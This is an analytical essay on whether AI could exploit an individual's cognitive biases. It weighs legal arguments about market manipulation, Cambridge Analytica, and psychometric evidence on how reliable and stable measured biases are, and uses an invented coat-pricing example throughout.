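# Are individual cognitive biases stable enough for AI to target them personally?

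## What would an AI need in order to exploit one person's biases?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of accuracy or consistency in judgement or choice. In anchoring, for example, people who have just seen a number tend to give estimates close to it, even when the number is irrelevant to the question. Researchers have documented several dozen such biases, mostly by comparing the average answers of groups of volunteers. A common warning is that AI will identify each person's biases and exploit them in selling, campaigning or fraud.

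Take an online shop with an AI sales assistant. A coat costs $80, and most customers see that price and nothing else. When a customer's browsing and past chats suggest that she is prone to anchoring, the assistant adds a line saying that the coat was $160. The higher number makes $80 look cheap, and some of these customers buy a coat that they would otherwise have left on the rail. For the shop to profit from picking out these customers, five things have to be true:

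1. People differ. The "was" price has to move some customers a good deal more than others.
2. The difference lasts. A customer who was easy to anchor in March, when the shop collected its data, still has to be easy to anchor in October.
3. The difference transfers. The shop may have picked up the weakness somewhere else, perhaps in how she bid for a second-hand lamp, and her behaviour there has to predict what she does with coats.
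4. The machine can measure the difference from the data it has, which will usually be clicks, purchases and conversation rather than psychological tests.
5. Using the difference beats the best generic message, meaning the single message that works best on average when everyone receives it.

A shop that detects and exploits a customer's weakness within one conversation needs the difference between that customer and others to last only a few minutes. But customers must still differ in their biases, and the shop has much less data for measuring those differences.

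An invented example illustrates the condition about generic messages, which is easy to overlook. Suppose 1,000 customers look at the coat. For half of them, the "was" price raises the chance of buying by 6 percentage points. The other half distrust it, and their chance falls by 2 points. If the shop shows everyone the "was" price, it gains 30 sales and loses 10, for a net gain of 20. An assistant that could sort customers perfectly would show it only to the first half and gain all 30. Its targeting gain, the extra effect over the best generic message, would be 10 sales.

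If the assistant sorts only 70% of each half correctly, it shows the line to 350 of the susceptible customers and, by mistake, to 150 of the suspicious ones. That gains 21 sales and loses 3, for a net gain of 18, which is worse than having no profile. On these numbers, the assistant has to be right more than 75% of the time for its profile to improve on showing the line to everyone. If nobody found the line suspicious, even a perfect profile would add nothing, because the shop would show the line to every customer anyway.

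### Some terms from psychology

A bias's group effect is its average size across people. If customers who see "was $160" will pay $12 more for the coat, on average, than customers who don't, the group effect is $12. An individual difference is how much one customer's true bias differs from other people's. A bias can have a large group effect and almost no individual differences. If seeing the old price raises what every customer will pay by about $12, anchoring is real and profitable, but the assistant has no especially susceptible customers to target.

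A trait is a lasting characteristic, while a state is a passing condition such as tiredness or distress. A person's tendency to rely on the first number she sees is a trait if it lasts all year, but reflects a state if it appears only at midnight after a bad day. Writers on manipulation often fail to distinguish the two.

Cognitive control is the ability to stick to a goal and override an automatic response. Psychologists often measure it with reaction-time tasks, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A shopper on a budget needs this control to put the $160 out of her mind, so a seller might look for shoppers whose control is weak, even though weak control isn't itself a bias.

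Another requirement is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, measured from 0 to 1. Suppose a bathroom scale's reading varies randomly by a kilogram or two each time someone steps on it. It will still rank a toddler, a teenager and their father correctly, because their weights are tens of kilograms apart. But if boxers from a single weight class use the same scale, their order will be mostly luck, because their weights differ by less than the readings vary. (A scale that always reads exactly three kilograms heavy would get everyone's weight wrong but still rank them correctly.) A test of anchoring can fail in the same way if customers barely differ in how strongly anchoring affects them, since a little randomness in their answers is then enough to scramble the ranking.

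### From everybody's biases to each person's

The worry that sellers would profit from people's biases is older than modern AI. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, the American legal scholars Hanson and Kysar (1999) called the practice "market manipulation". Other legal scholars had begun to add biases to their economic models but treated them as fixed. Hanson and Kysar objected that a bias regular enough for a scholar to model is also regular enough for a manufacturer to use. If people depart from rationality in predictable ways, they wrote, "others will exploit those tendencies for gain." They expected manufacturers to use advertising, promotion and pricing to make products seem safer than they are, regardless of warning labels. In a second article with the same main title, Hanson and Kysar (1999) gathered evidence from marketing research, supermarkets, petrol stations and, above all,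 the cigarette industry.

Hanson and Kysar described cognitive biases as affecting "us all with uncanny consistency" and stressed that education and intelligence do not protect people from them. A seller who believes this has no reason to study individual customers.

Fifteen years later, the law professor Ryan Calo extended the claim to individuals in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). He argued that firms which deal with people through screens can record every interaction and redesign it for each customer. They could therefore discover "the specific ways each individual consumer deviates from rational decisionmaking, however idiosyncratic", and profit from them. This is the original version of the strong claim, and later versions add little beyond better technology.

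Exploiting a bias can mean using one that nearly everyone has or using one person's unusual weakness. A price of $9.99, which Calo uses to explain the older theory, works because most shoppers read it as closer to $9 than to $10. A subscription that renews unless the customer cancels works because most people stick with the status quo. Neither needs a profile. An AI can get better at exploiting common biases without knowing anything about the individual, by trying many versions on many people and keeping the one that works best. Only exploiting one person's unusual weakness requires all five conditions. Evidence that AI can exploit common biases therefore doesn't show that it can target an individual's.

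Calo also proposed that a firm could find the weaknesses by modelling what a rational customer would do, then searching millions of transactions for departures from the model. He conceded that such a model is probably infeasible, since an investment that is sensible for a young person may be foolish for a pensioner. He suggested instead looking for departures from typical behaviour, or from a customer's own habits, and noting which ones favoured the firm. The firm might find a departure that occurs only in the mornings, in airports, or when a web page has an orange background. Such findings could be worth a lot of money, but they are facts about situations, so a firm could use them on anyone in the same situation.

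Calo's case that people differ is weaker. He wrote that anchoring may greatly affect one person and not affect another, and supported the general point by noting that some subjects in published experiments show no effect. But a subject can show no effect on one occasion by chance. And when each participant sees only one version of a question, researchers can't observe the effect on any one person, because they have no second answer to compare with the first.

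He did sketch an experiment to test this. The experimenter would show someone a high number and ask for the population of France, then later show the same person a low number and ask for the population of England. The gap between the two answers, compared with other people's gaps, would measure that person's anchoring bias. This is the right sort of design because it compares each person with herself. But with only two questions, a person who knows the population of France will look immune to anchoring, and would look quite different if the second country were Peru.

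Several of Calo's most vivid examples concern temporary states. He cites a marketing study which reported that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and recommended selling beauty products at these "prime vulnerability moments". He also imagines a dieter who gets an offer on his phone from the nearest doughnut shop when his willpower is lowest. The Monday advice applies to women as a group, not to particular individuals. The doughnut offer is tailored to one person, but it relies more on his diet, location and mood than on any lasting bias.

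### Cambridge Analytica

The idea reached the general public through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and built psychological profiles of American voters. Christopher Wylie, its former director of research, told The Observer that the firm had built models to exploit what it knew about people and "target their inner demons". *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie*, given to the British Parliament, traces the approach to military information operations. One of their aims, he wrote, is to "identify and then exploit mental vulnerabilities", and Cambridge Analytica's job was to adapt such methods to politics.

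Wylie's evidence touches on two of the five conditions, whether differences last and whether they can be measured. He called a voter's personality "an enduring characteristic (like gender)", so a profile made for one campaign would serve for the next. He was much less confident about measurement, at least with the data that the firm bought on the open market. The firm boasted of 4,000 to 5,000 data points per voter, but he said many of those features were blank for 95% to 98% of the people in the file, which left too little for psychological targeting. This was part of his argument that the Facebook data must have mattered. But his evidence concerns personality, and knowing that a voter is neurotic or extroverted is not the same as knowing how far an anchor will move her. Wylie offered no measurements of biases.

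Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data to establish what the firm had done. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the firm had built its models mainly with "off the shelf" analytical tools. It also found signs that the firm's own staff were uneasy about what their leaders were telling the public about its influence. These findings make the company's sales claims poor evidence that its adverts worked. They don't show that the adverts failed, because the ICO was investigating breaches of data law and did not test whether the adverts changed anyone's vote.

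### The claim about AI

Recent writers have made much the same claim about AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, a working paper, the independent researcher Gesnot (2025) writes that AI can "learn our individual psychological weaknesses and then use them to steer our decisions". He suggests, for instance, that a shop could adjust its "only 2 items left" warnings to buyers who are sensitive to scarcity. But the main experimental support he cites is a set of adverts fitted to personality traits such as extroversion, so, as with Cambridge Analytica, the evidence is not about biases.

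In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) make a more careful version of this argument, drawing on law and economics. They accept that sellers exploited biased customers long before algorithms, but argue that algorithms make the problem much worse by revealing which gaps in knowledge or rationality affect a particular customer's demand. They think that personal treatment usually benefits well-informed, rational customers and often harms the rest. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) repeat in *Algorithmic Harm* that "unsophisticated" consumers are the most exposed. In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill said he was troubled by the idea of paying more than someone else "just because I suffered from a greater cognitive bias than you do".

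In principle, personal targeting has the most to offer in pricing. A single price for everyone is always a compromise because a high price drives away customers who won't pay it, whereas a seller can show everyone a "was" label if it puts nobody off. But this argument only covers what would happen if sellers could identify the biased customers. It also doesn't separate bias from ignorance. A customer who overpays because she doesn't know what coats cost may have no unusual bias, and what she doesn't know is probably easier to find out than how she reasons.

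### The sceptical view

Even if biases are real, AI persuades people and firms exploit biases whenever it is profitable, fitting the exploitation to one person may add little. Calo, writing before the current generation of AI, observed that the gains to firms from market manipulation had "proven only marginal to date", though he expected data to change that. An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 gives more direct reason for doubt, because messages written for a particular reader persuaded about as well as untargeted ones. According to the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Helen Margetts, one of the two researchers, said that the finding challenged "grand claims" by the leaders of big technology firms. Kobi Hackenburg, the other researcher, was more guarded, saying that either fitting text to the reader doesn't do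 much or GPT-4 was bad at it. If GPT-4 was bad at it, newer models might do better, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

The real retail case most like the coat is also weaker evidence than it looks. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) compared 193 sets of screenshots from volunteers who filled identical baskets on the grocery platform Instacart at the same moment. At one shop in Washington, everyone saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some people and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. In Seattle, crackers selling for $3.99 were shown with "original" prices of $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69.

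Groundwork Collaborative couldn't say why some shoppers saw a bigger discount. Age, race, gender and income did not explain who got which sale price, but the researchers didn't run that check on the crossed-out prices. Instacart said it had assigned customers to its price tests at random, to learn how sensitive shoppers are to prices "at a macro level". But it told the investigators that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company was ending the tests.

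If Instacart's account is right, this was a search for the best generic price. A seller can use random tests of that kind to learn which "was" price works best on average. To learn how susceptible one shopper is, the seller would have to show her many different "was" prices and see how she responded to each, but her ketchup purchases offer only a limited number of chances to do that.

A firm doesn't need to diagnose anchoring, or know any psychology, to exploit a customer's biases. As Calo pointed out, a seller who finds a profitable pattern doesn't need to know why it exists, so a machine could simply learn what each customer responds to. For this to work, the customer's responses still have to differ from other people's, persist until the next sale, carry over to the next product and be detectable in the data.

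## Why can an effect that almost everyone shows fail to tell people apart?

Researchers originally designed the Stroop task, a colour-naming test of cognitive control, to study how minds work in general. A volunteer might see the word "red" in blue letters and have to press the key for blue. Most people read the word automatically, so they answer more slowly than when the word and its colour match. In the flanker task, another test of cognitive control, the volunteer reports whether the middle arrow points left or right and tries to ignore the arrows around it. People are slower when those arrows point the other way. In both tasks, a person's score is their average time on conflicting trials minus their average time on matching ones.

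Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, mention a project in which several laboratories reran the same experiments and reproduced the Stroop effect at every attempt, which is rare in psychology. They argue that nearly everyone responds to tasks like the Stroop task in much the same way, which makes these tasks work well as experiments but also tends to make them bad at ranking people.

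### Two towns and one label

When people take a test twice, researchers often express its reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

Variance measures spread, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the scores. The variance between people is the spread of their true scores. Error variance comes from changes that differ from person to person, as when one volunteer sleeps badly before the first session and another before the second. Variance between sessions comes from a shift that everyone shares, such as getting faster with practice.

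An invented example shows why the first of these matters so much. Suppose a researcher visits two towns and measures how many extra dollars each shopper will pay for the coat after seeing the "was $160" label. In both towns, the average is $12 and the random measurement errors have a standard deviation of $4, which gives a variance of 16.

In Northtown, shoppers differ a lot, and their true figures have a standard deviation of $8, which is a variance of 64. If nothing shifts between sessions, the ICC is 64 ÷ (64 + 16), or 0.80. In Southtown, the standard deviation is only $2, a variance of 4, so the ICC is 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.20. The label works equally well in both towns and the researcher measures it equally well, but the test is much better at telling shoppers apart in Northtown than in Southtown.

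Two Northtown shoppers who are one standard deviation above and below the average have true figures of $20 and $4. If the researcher measures each of them once, she will rank them in the wrong order about one time in 400. The equivalent pair in Southtown have true figures of $14 and $10, and she will rank them in the wrong order about one time in four.

But if she only wanted to show that the label works, Southtown would be the better place to test it. The scores she records there have a variance of 20, compared with 80 in Northtown, so she needs only a quarter as many shoppers to estimate the average equally precisely. The differences between people that make it possible to rank them also make an average effect harder to estimate, which is known as the reliability paradox.

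Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, varied measurement error and differences between people separately in simulated data. More measurement error worsened the ranking of people and made the average effect harder to detect. Larger differences between people improved the ranking but also made the average effect harder to detect. Experimenters therefore have a reason to prefer tasks on which people hardly differ. Hedge and colleagues suggest that the field has in effect selected for such tasks, because researchers kept using the ones that gave clear results.

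### Seven tasks, three weeks apart

Hedge and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by giving seven well-known tasks to three groups of undergraduates (50, 62 and 42 students). Each student came for two 90-minute sessions about three weeks apart, at the same time of day. The first two groups did the same four tasks, so each of those tasks has two reliability figures. The third group did the other three tasks. All the students also filled in a 59-item questionnaire on impulsivity.

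| Task | What the score measures | Reliability (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Slowing when a word conflicts with its colour | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Flanker | Slowing when the surrounding arrows conflict | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Go/no-go | How often people press a key when they should hold back | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Stop-signal | Estimated time needed to cancel a response | 0.36 and 0.49 |
| Posner cueing | Slowing when an arrow points to the wrong place | 0.70 |
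| SNARC | Slowing when small numbers need the right hand and large ones the left | 0.22 |
| Navon, interference | Slowing when small letters form a different large letter | 0.14 |
| Navon, large-letter advantage | Extra time to identify the small letters rather than the large one | 0 |
| Impulsivity questionnaire | Five aspects of impulsiveness | 0.70 to 0.91 |

By the usual conventions, a reliability of 0.4 is moderate, 0.6 is good and 0.8 is excellent, and doctors would want about 0.8 before relying on a test for a patient. The clearest example of the paradox is the large-letter advantage in the Navon task. The effect was highly robust and about the same size in both sessions, but a student's score in the first session did not predict her rank in the second.

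These are rough estimates, because the groups were small. For the flanker cost in the first group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.61. The Posner figure falls from 0.70 to 0.56 without one unusual participant. But the researchers found that students varied about as much on these tasks as samples from the general population do, so the low figures probably aren't peculiar to undergraduates. The questionnaire results also show that a suitable instrument could tell these students apart. (That doesn't make the questionnaire right, since someone can give the same mistaken account of himself twice.)

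The Stroop and flanker results are a real example of the two towns' problem. The typical error in one student's flanker effect was 15 milliseconds in both groups, compared with 21 milliseconds in one group and 24 in the other for the Stroop effect. The flanker task was more precise, but it was worse at ranking students because they differed less in their flanker effects.

If true scores and errors both follow a bell curve, a test with a reliability of 0.40 places about 72% of people in the correct half of the population, and one with 0.66 places about 80%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The shop in the coat example had to sort more than 75% of its customers correctly before its profiles beat showing the label to everyone, which requires a reliability above 0.50. This is only a rough guide, because a test most often missorts people near the middle, where mistakes would usually matter least.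 But the calculation also assumes that the shop has tested what it wants to exploit, and a Stroop task is very different from shopping for a coat.

### What subtraction removes

Most of the low figures in the table are for difference scores, which researchers calculate by subtracting performance in one condition from performance in another. For example, on the flanker task, the average times of students in the first group had a reliability of 0.74 on matching trials and 0.66 on conflicting trials, but the difference between those times had a reliability of only 0.40.

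Suppose Ann takes 480 milliseconds on matching trials and 520 on conflicting ones, while Ben takes 600 and 645. Ben is at least 120 milliseconds slower in both conditions, and almost any retest will show the same. But Ann's flanker cost is 40 milliseconds and Ben's is 45, a gap of 5 milliseconds that could easily reverse next time. Subtraction removes Ben's general slowness, as the researcher intends, but that slowness was most of what distinguished him from Ann.

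The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the real difference between students is lost when their matching times are subtracted from their conflicting times to get the flanker cost. The typical error was 24 milliseconds for matching trials and 32 for conflicting trials, but only 15 for the flanker cost. Subtraction reduced the error because some of it was common to both conditions, as when a student is sluggish all afternoon. If we ignore any shift between sessions, the reliabilities imply that students' true times had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds on matching trials and 45 on conflicting trials, while their true flanker costs had a standard deviation of about 12. Subtraction therefore cut the error by a little under half, but it cut the real differences between students by more than two-thirds.

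Researchers can't solve this by leaving out the subtraction, because they would then be ranking people by general speed. Measuring a bias requires a subtraction too. What a shopper will pay after seeing "was $160" depends mostly on her income and how much she likes the coat. To measure the label's effect on her, the shop has to compare that figure with what she would have paid without it. Calo's proposed test of anchoring, which puts a high number before one question and a low number before another, also produces a difference score.

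Subtracting one score from another does little harm to reliability when the score being subtracted is close to zero. People rarely make mistakes on matching trials in the flanker task, so the difference in error rates mainly reflects mistakes on conflicting trials. The reliability of this difference was 0.58 in one group and 0.72 in the other, higher than that of the difference in speed. In the Navon task, a similar score based on errors had a reliability of 0.82, the highest for any task in the three studies, though it was 0.74 without one student who made an unusual number of mistakes.

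### How much room is there to differ?

The psychologists Jeffrey Rouder and Julia Haaf have argued that true differences between people on tasks like these have to be small. Someone with a truly negative Stroop effect would name a colour faster when the word contradicts it, and it is hard to see how anyone's mind could work that way. A person might get a negative score by chance, but her true effect is presumably zero or more. Suppose the average effect is 50 milliseconds. If true effects follow a bell curve and almost nobody is below zero, the standard deviation can't be much more than 25 milliseconds, because with a larger spread more than one person in 40 would have a truly negative effect.

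A spread of 25 milliseconds is small compared with how much a person's responses vary randomly from trial to trial. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, reanalysed trial-by-trial data from 24 tasks and estimated that trial noise was about eight times as large as the true variation between people. Averaging over more trials reduces the noise but does not increase the true differences between people.

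The argument depends on how the effect is distributed as well as on its average. Nine shoppers in ten might pay $5 extra because of the "was" label while the tenth pays $75 extra. The average would still be $12 and everyone would still show the effect, but the shop would have a strong reason to look for the tenth shopper. An average can't rule out a small, highly susceptible minority, so researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly to find out whether one exists.

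The argument also fails if a tactic can push people in opposite directions, as the "was" price did with the customers who distrusted it. People can then differ greatly even when the average effect is tiny. Such tactics offer the most scope for personal targeting, but they are less likely to become famous laboratory effects, because an experimenter who looks only at the average may conclude that the tactic does little.

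### The same problem in other tests

Later research suggests that the Cardiff results are not limited to a few tasks. In *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (2017), Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues examined tests of self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour to reach long-term goals. They reviewed earlier studies and had 150 people complete 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires twice, an average of 115 days apart. The tasks were less reliable than the questionnaires. The review in the journal version, *Large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (2019), covered 154 articles and 17,550 people. The average reliability of the tasks in that literature was 0.61, which would count as good, but larger studies tended to find lower figures, so the average is probably too high.

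In *Are we capturing individual differences?*, Pennington, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that measure how people respond to one another. They tested 150 people, mostly young women at a British university, twice within three weeks. In one task, participants judged how many discs on a wall either they or a person in the picture could see. They took 713 milliseconds on average when both could see the same number and 797 when the numbers differed. This is a very large effect for psychology, and if the scores followed a bell curve, about nine people in ten would show it. But the score for each person's difficulty with conflicting views had a reliability of just 0.28.

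The same task also gave a simpler score, the average time people took to report the other person's view when it differed from their own. This score involved no subtraction, and its reliability was 0.60. The four lowest reliabilities in the study all came from difference scores, while the scales of an empathy questionnaire had reliabilities between 0.76 and 0.83.

Psychologists also use the word "bias" for quick associations and habits of attention, which don't necessarily involve an error of judgement, and they have often tried to measure these in individuals. The best-known test is the Implicit Association Test. Its race version compares how fast people sort faces and words when white faces share a key with pleasant words and when black faces share that key instead. The test's reliability was 0.49 in the study by Pennington and colleagues, similar to earlier findings.

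Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, examined what that sort of reliability means for a person who wants to know her own score. They used data from Project Implicit, a website that lets the public take these tests and, until it changed its feedback, told visitors how biased they were. They repeatedly resampled each person's responses to estimate how far her score might have moved by chance. For someone who scored exactly zero on the race test, which the site called no bias, the plausible range ran from a moderate bias in one direction to a moderate bias in the other. For a score of 0.35, the site's threshold for moderate bias, the range was 0.02 to 0.68. This type of test was the most precise of the six they compared.

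The dot-probe task, a popular test of attention, has done even worse. Two pictures, perhaps one pleasant and one unpleasant, appear side by side and vanish, and then a mark appears where one of them was. If someone responds faster to marks that replace unpleasant pictures, she was presumably already looking there. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people's scores are almost no help in predicting their scores a week later. Often, even scores from the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials of a single session don't agree.

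### What a low reliability leaves open

An effect can be real and still have low reliability. The large-letter advantage in the Navon task had a reliability of zero, yet Hedge and colleagues found it every time they tested for it.

The low figures also don't mean that people changed between sessions. Hedge and colleagues checked this by comparing the first half of a session with the second half, and odd-numbered trials with even-numbered ones. If people's cognitive control had drifted over the three weeks, these comparisons should have given much higher figures than the comparisons between sessions. For most of the main scores they did not (the stop-signal task was an exception, probably because of how it adjusts its difficulty). The researchers concluded that the students differed too little from one another for the differences to stand out from measurement error. An AI that tried to detect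 and exploit a weakness within a single conversation would therefore face the same problem.

People can still differ when a test's reliability is low. Even a reliability of 0.40 means that 40% of the variation in scores is real, and the same test would be more reliable in a population that varied more, as it was in Northtown. Karvelis and Diaconescu showed that low reliability is also a problem when comparing groups, such as patients and healthy people, though some researchers have suggested otherwise. When researchers express the gap between two groups in standard deviations, as they usually do, a reliability of 0.40 makes it look about 37% smaller than it is. If they used an unreliable test to form the groups, some people will also be in the wrong group.

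However, random errors don't change the expected dollar gap between two groups that a seller can identify without a test, such as younger and older customers. They only make the gap harder to detect, and a shop with millions of customers can average them out. The shop could learn that the "was" price adds $13 for one age group and $11 for another without learning which members of either group are easiest to influence.

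## Do people keep the same biases over months and years?

Hedge and colleagues retested their students after three weeks, mostly on tasks that measured cognitive control. The most extensive evidence on biases over several years comes from the economists Stango and Zinman (2020), who tested 845 adults for 25 biases in a survey that began in 2014 and retested them in 2017 for *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*. They could find comparable repeat measurements of individuals in earlier research for only four of the 25 biases.

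In Stango and Zinman's study, a person's score in the first survey was a poor predictor of their score in the second. They concluded that biases are stable, and they may well be right about people's underlying tendencies, but a seller can only use the scores.

### An hour of questions

The volunteers belonged to the American Life Panel, a standing group that the research institute RAND recruits to represent the US population. Each round took about an hour, split into two sessions roughly two weeks apart, so the economists shortened many laboratory tasks. Of the 1,427 people who completed the first round, 845 also completed the second. Dropouts probably didn't distort the results much, because these 845 closely resembled the original group, though a slightly larger share had degrees.

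The 25 biases come from 17 sources, because people can go wrong in two directions on eight of those 17. For example, someone who hears that a fair coin has landed heads nine times in a row may think the chance of a tenth head is below 50% (the gambler's fallacy) or above 50% (the hot-hand fallacy).

In the appendix to the later journal version, Stango and Zinman describe the tasks. To test for loss aversion, they offered a 50-50 chance of winning $80 or losing $50, first once and then six times over, and counted anyone who refused either offer as loss-averse. To test for ambiguity aversion, they offered $500 for drawing a green ball from either a bag with 45 green balls and 55 yellow ones or a bag with an unknown mix, and counted those who chose the first bag as ambiguity-averse. They also asked what $200 would be worth after two years at 10% interest. The answer is $242, but many people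 said $240 because they forgot the interest on the interest. Almost all the prizes were imaginary. Anchoring, the bias in the coat example, was not among the 25.

For each bias, the economists labeled each person as biased or unbiased and ranked everyone by how biased they were.

### Did people keep their labels?

On average, 43% of people showed a given bias in the first round and 42% in the second, and no bias became more or less common by more than seven percentage points. But the percentages would also stay steady if some people lost a bias while a similar number gained it, so they don't show whether individuals kept the same biases.

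On average, 73% of people had the same label in both rounds, but many labels would match by chance. Suppose 43% of people show a bias in each round, and the second set of labels is unrelated to the first. About 18.5% of people (0.43 × 0.43) would then be biased both times and about 32.5% (0.57 × 0.57) would be unbiased both times, so about 51% would keep their label by chance.

The 51% baseline is too low because many of the 25 biases are much more common or much rarer than 43%. When nearly everyone has the same label, most labels will match by chance. If we calculate chance agreement separately for each bias, using the shares that Stango and Zinman report, it averages about 64%. The real labels match only nine percentage points more often than that.

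Stango and Zinman offered people an extra $10 for completing a very short survey, which would open a day later and stay open for 24 hours. In the first round, 97% said they would do it and 14% did. Stango and Zinman treat this as a test of memory, and note that such forgetfulness can make people miss out on rebates. Their figures imply that roughly three-quarters of those who forgot in the first round forgot again three years later, compared with roughly 70% of those who had remembered. A firm that profits when customers forget to claim a rebate would therefore gain very little from knowing who forgot last time, and could simply offer the rebate to everyone.

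### Did people keep their ranks?

Someone who barely counts as biased gets the same label as someone with an extreme bias, so ranks carry more information than labels. The correlation between people's ranks in the first and second rounds averaged 0.33, where 0 would mean the ranks were unrelated and 1 would mean everyone kept the same rank. For individual biases, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.59.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 means that of every 100 people in the most biased quarter, about 39 would still be there after three years, compared with 25 by chance. If a firm made a list of its most biased customers, most of them would no longer belong on it three years later, at least as measured by the same test.

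The table gives results for ten of the biases. The figures for chance come from the calculation above, and the last column shows the correlations corrected for measurement error.

| Bias | Same label both times | Expected by chance | Rank correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being 100% sure of something uncertain | 72% | 51% | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Overrating one's intelligence compared with other people's | 71% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
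| Underestimating how savings grow | 78% | 51% | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Loss aversion | 69% | 53% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 76% | 62% | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 72% | 62% | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Making inconsistent choices | 58% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Forgetting a promised task | 69% | 67% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Present bias about money | 64% | 62% | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Undervaluing certainty | 65% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.82 |
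| Average of all 25 | 73% | 64% | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The same people also took tests of knowledge and ability, and these scores were much more stable. The correlation over three years was 0.81 for financial literacy, 0.75 for a test of reasoning with number series and 0.48 for a short Stroop task. Bar-Gill and colleagues worry about both customers who lack knowledge and customers who are biased. This evidence suggests that a seller could keep track of the first group much more easily.

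Rank correlations can also be low because people hardly differ, as with the shoppers of Southtown. The row on inconsistent choices is probably an example. In that task, people made 11 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts, knowing that a computer would pick one at random and pay out only what was in it. The economists checked whether any consistent set of preferences could explain all 11 decisions. About half the people were inconsistent to some degree, but the median person's inconsistencies wasted only 0.2% of what she could have earned. When so many people are almost perfectly consistent, one careless choice can move someone a long way up or down the ranking.

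### How the correction works

A correlation of 0.33 could mean that people's biases changed a great deal or that the tests measured them badly. If the tests are equally reliable in both rounds, the two explanations combine in a simple way:

observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

The true correlation is the correlation between people's real tendencies in the two rounds, without measurement error. From an observed correlation of 0.33, a researcher can't tell whether nobody's tendencies changed but only 33% of the variation in scores was real (1 × 0.33), or the tests were perfect but people changed a lot (0.33 × 1).

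Stango and Zinman tried to separate them using instrumental variables, a method that here uses a person's other biases to check the one being studied.

Suppose a researcher selects people who scored 10 points above average for loss aversion in 2017. Some of them really are loss-averse, but others scored high because they misread the question or clicked the wrong box. She then finds that the same people scored only 4 points above average in 2014. They may have become more loss-averse, or many of them may have made mistakes in 2017 that they hadn't made in 2014.

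Now she instead picks everyone who avoided the bag with the unknown mix of balls in 2017. This group scored 5 points above average for loss aversion that year. Because she didn't pick anyone for their answer to the loss question, random errors on that question should cancel out, and the 5 points should be a real difference. If the same group was 4 points above average in 2014, the real difference in 2014 was four-fifths of the difference in 2017, which gives a stability of 0.80.

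Stango and Zinman did this for each bias, using nearly all the other biases at once. They left out measures that came from the same task, and they ran the comparison in both directions, from 2017 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2017. The average correlation rose from 0.33 to about 0.80. For 14 of the 25 biases, the margin of error included 1, which would mean that people's true ranks did not change at all. (True correlations can't exceed 1, but estimates like the 1.04 in the table can, because they also contain some error.)

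With the two averages, the formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.33 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.41, for the scores. On this estimate, about 59% of the variation in a typical score was noise.

### How far can we trust the corrected figure?

The correction assumes that a person's errors on different questions are unrelated to each other, and that her errors in 2014 are unrelated to her errors in 2017. This assumption could fail in two ways, which have opposite effects.

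Someone might be distracted one day and give several bad answers. The same distraction would then raise some people's loss aversion scores and put them in the researcher's group, so the 5 points would be partly accidental and the corrected figure would be too low. Stango and Zinman tested for this by adding measures that were likely to share errors with the bias in question, mostly because they came from the same task. The estimate fell substantially in four of six cases, including from 0.97 to 0.45 for inconsistent choices. They concluded that any remaining shared errors probably make biases look less stable than they are.

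But the corrected correlations could be too high if some people answered carelessly in both 2014 and 2017, because lasting carelessness can look like a lasting set of biases. When the economists kept only the people who seemed to take care over the survey, the uncorrected correlations hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't test the corrected correlations.

The method also picks up only the part of a bias that goes together with other biases. Loss aversion might have two ingredients, a lifelong dislike of uncertainty and the effect of recent changes in a person's finances. People who avoid the unknown bag may have more of the first ingredient, but there is no reason for them to have more of the second. As a group, their loss aversion would then be equally far above average in both years, and the researcher would conclude that loss aversion never changes, mistaking real changes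 in the second ingredient for measurement error. Stango and Zinman acknowledge that their method could lead to this mistake, though they think it unlikely.

The shared part of each bias also seems to be small. People's other biases, along with their income, education, cognitive skills, personality and other characteristics, explained on average only about 11% of the variation in their scores for a given bias. If about 41% of the variation is real, these predictors explain little more than a quarter of it. The figure of 0.80 therefore describes the stability of a fairly small part of each bias and may not apply to the rest.

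Other evidence also suggests that noise matters more than change. Stango and Zinman found that scores were no steadier among people whose households, finances and satisfaction with life had changed less over the three years. If biases shifted with circumstances, those people should have had steadier scores. Stango and Zinman also cite two studies that retested people after six months and found correlations of 0.40 for loss aversion, 0.24 for inconsistent choices and 0.21 for ambiguity aversion. Their own correlations after three years were 0.47 for loss aversion, 0.20 and 0.29 for two versions of inconsistent choices, and 0.24 for ambiguity aversion. The tests were not identical, but if people's biases drifted steadily, the correlations should have been lower than this after a gap six times as long.

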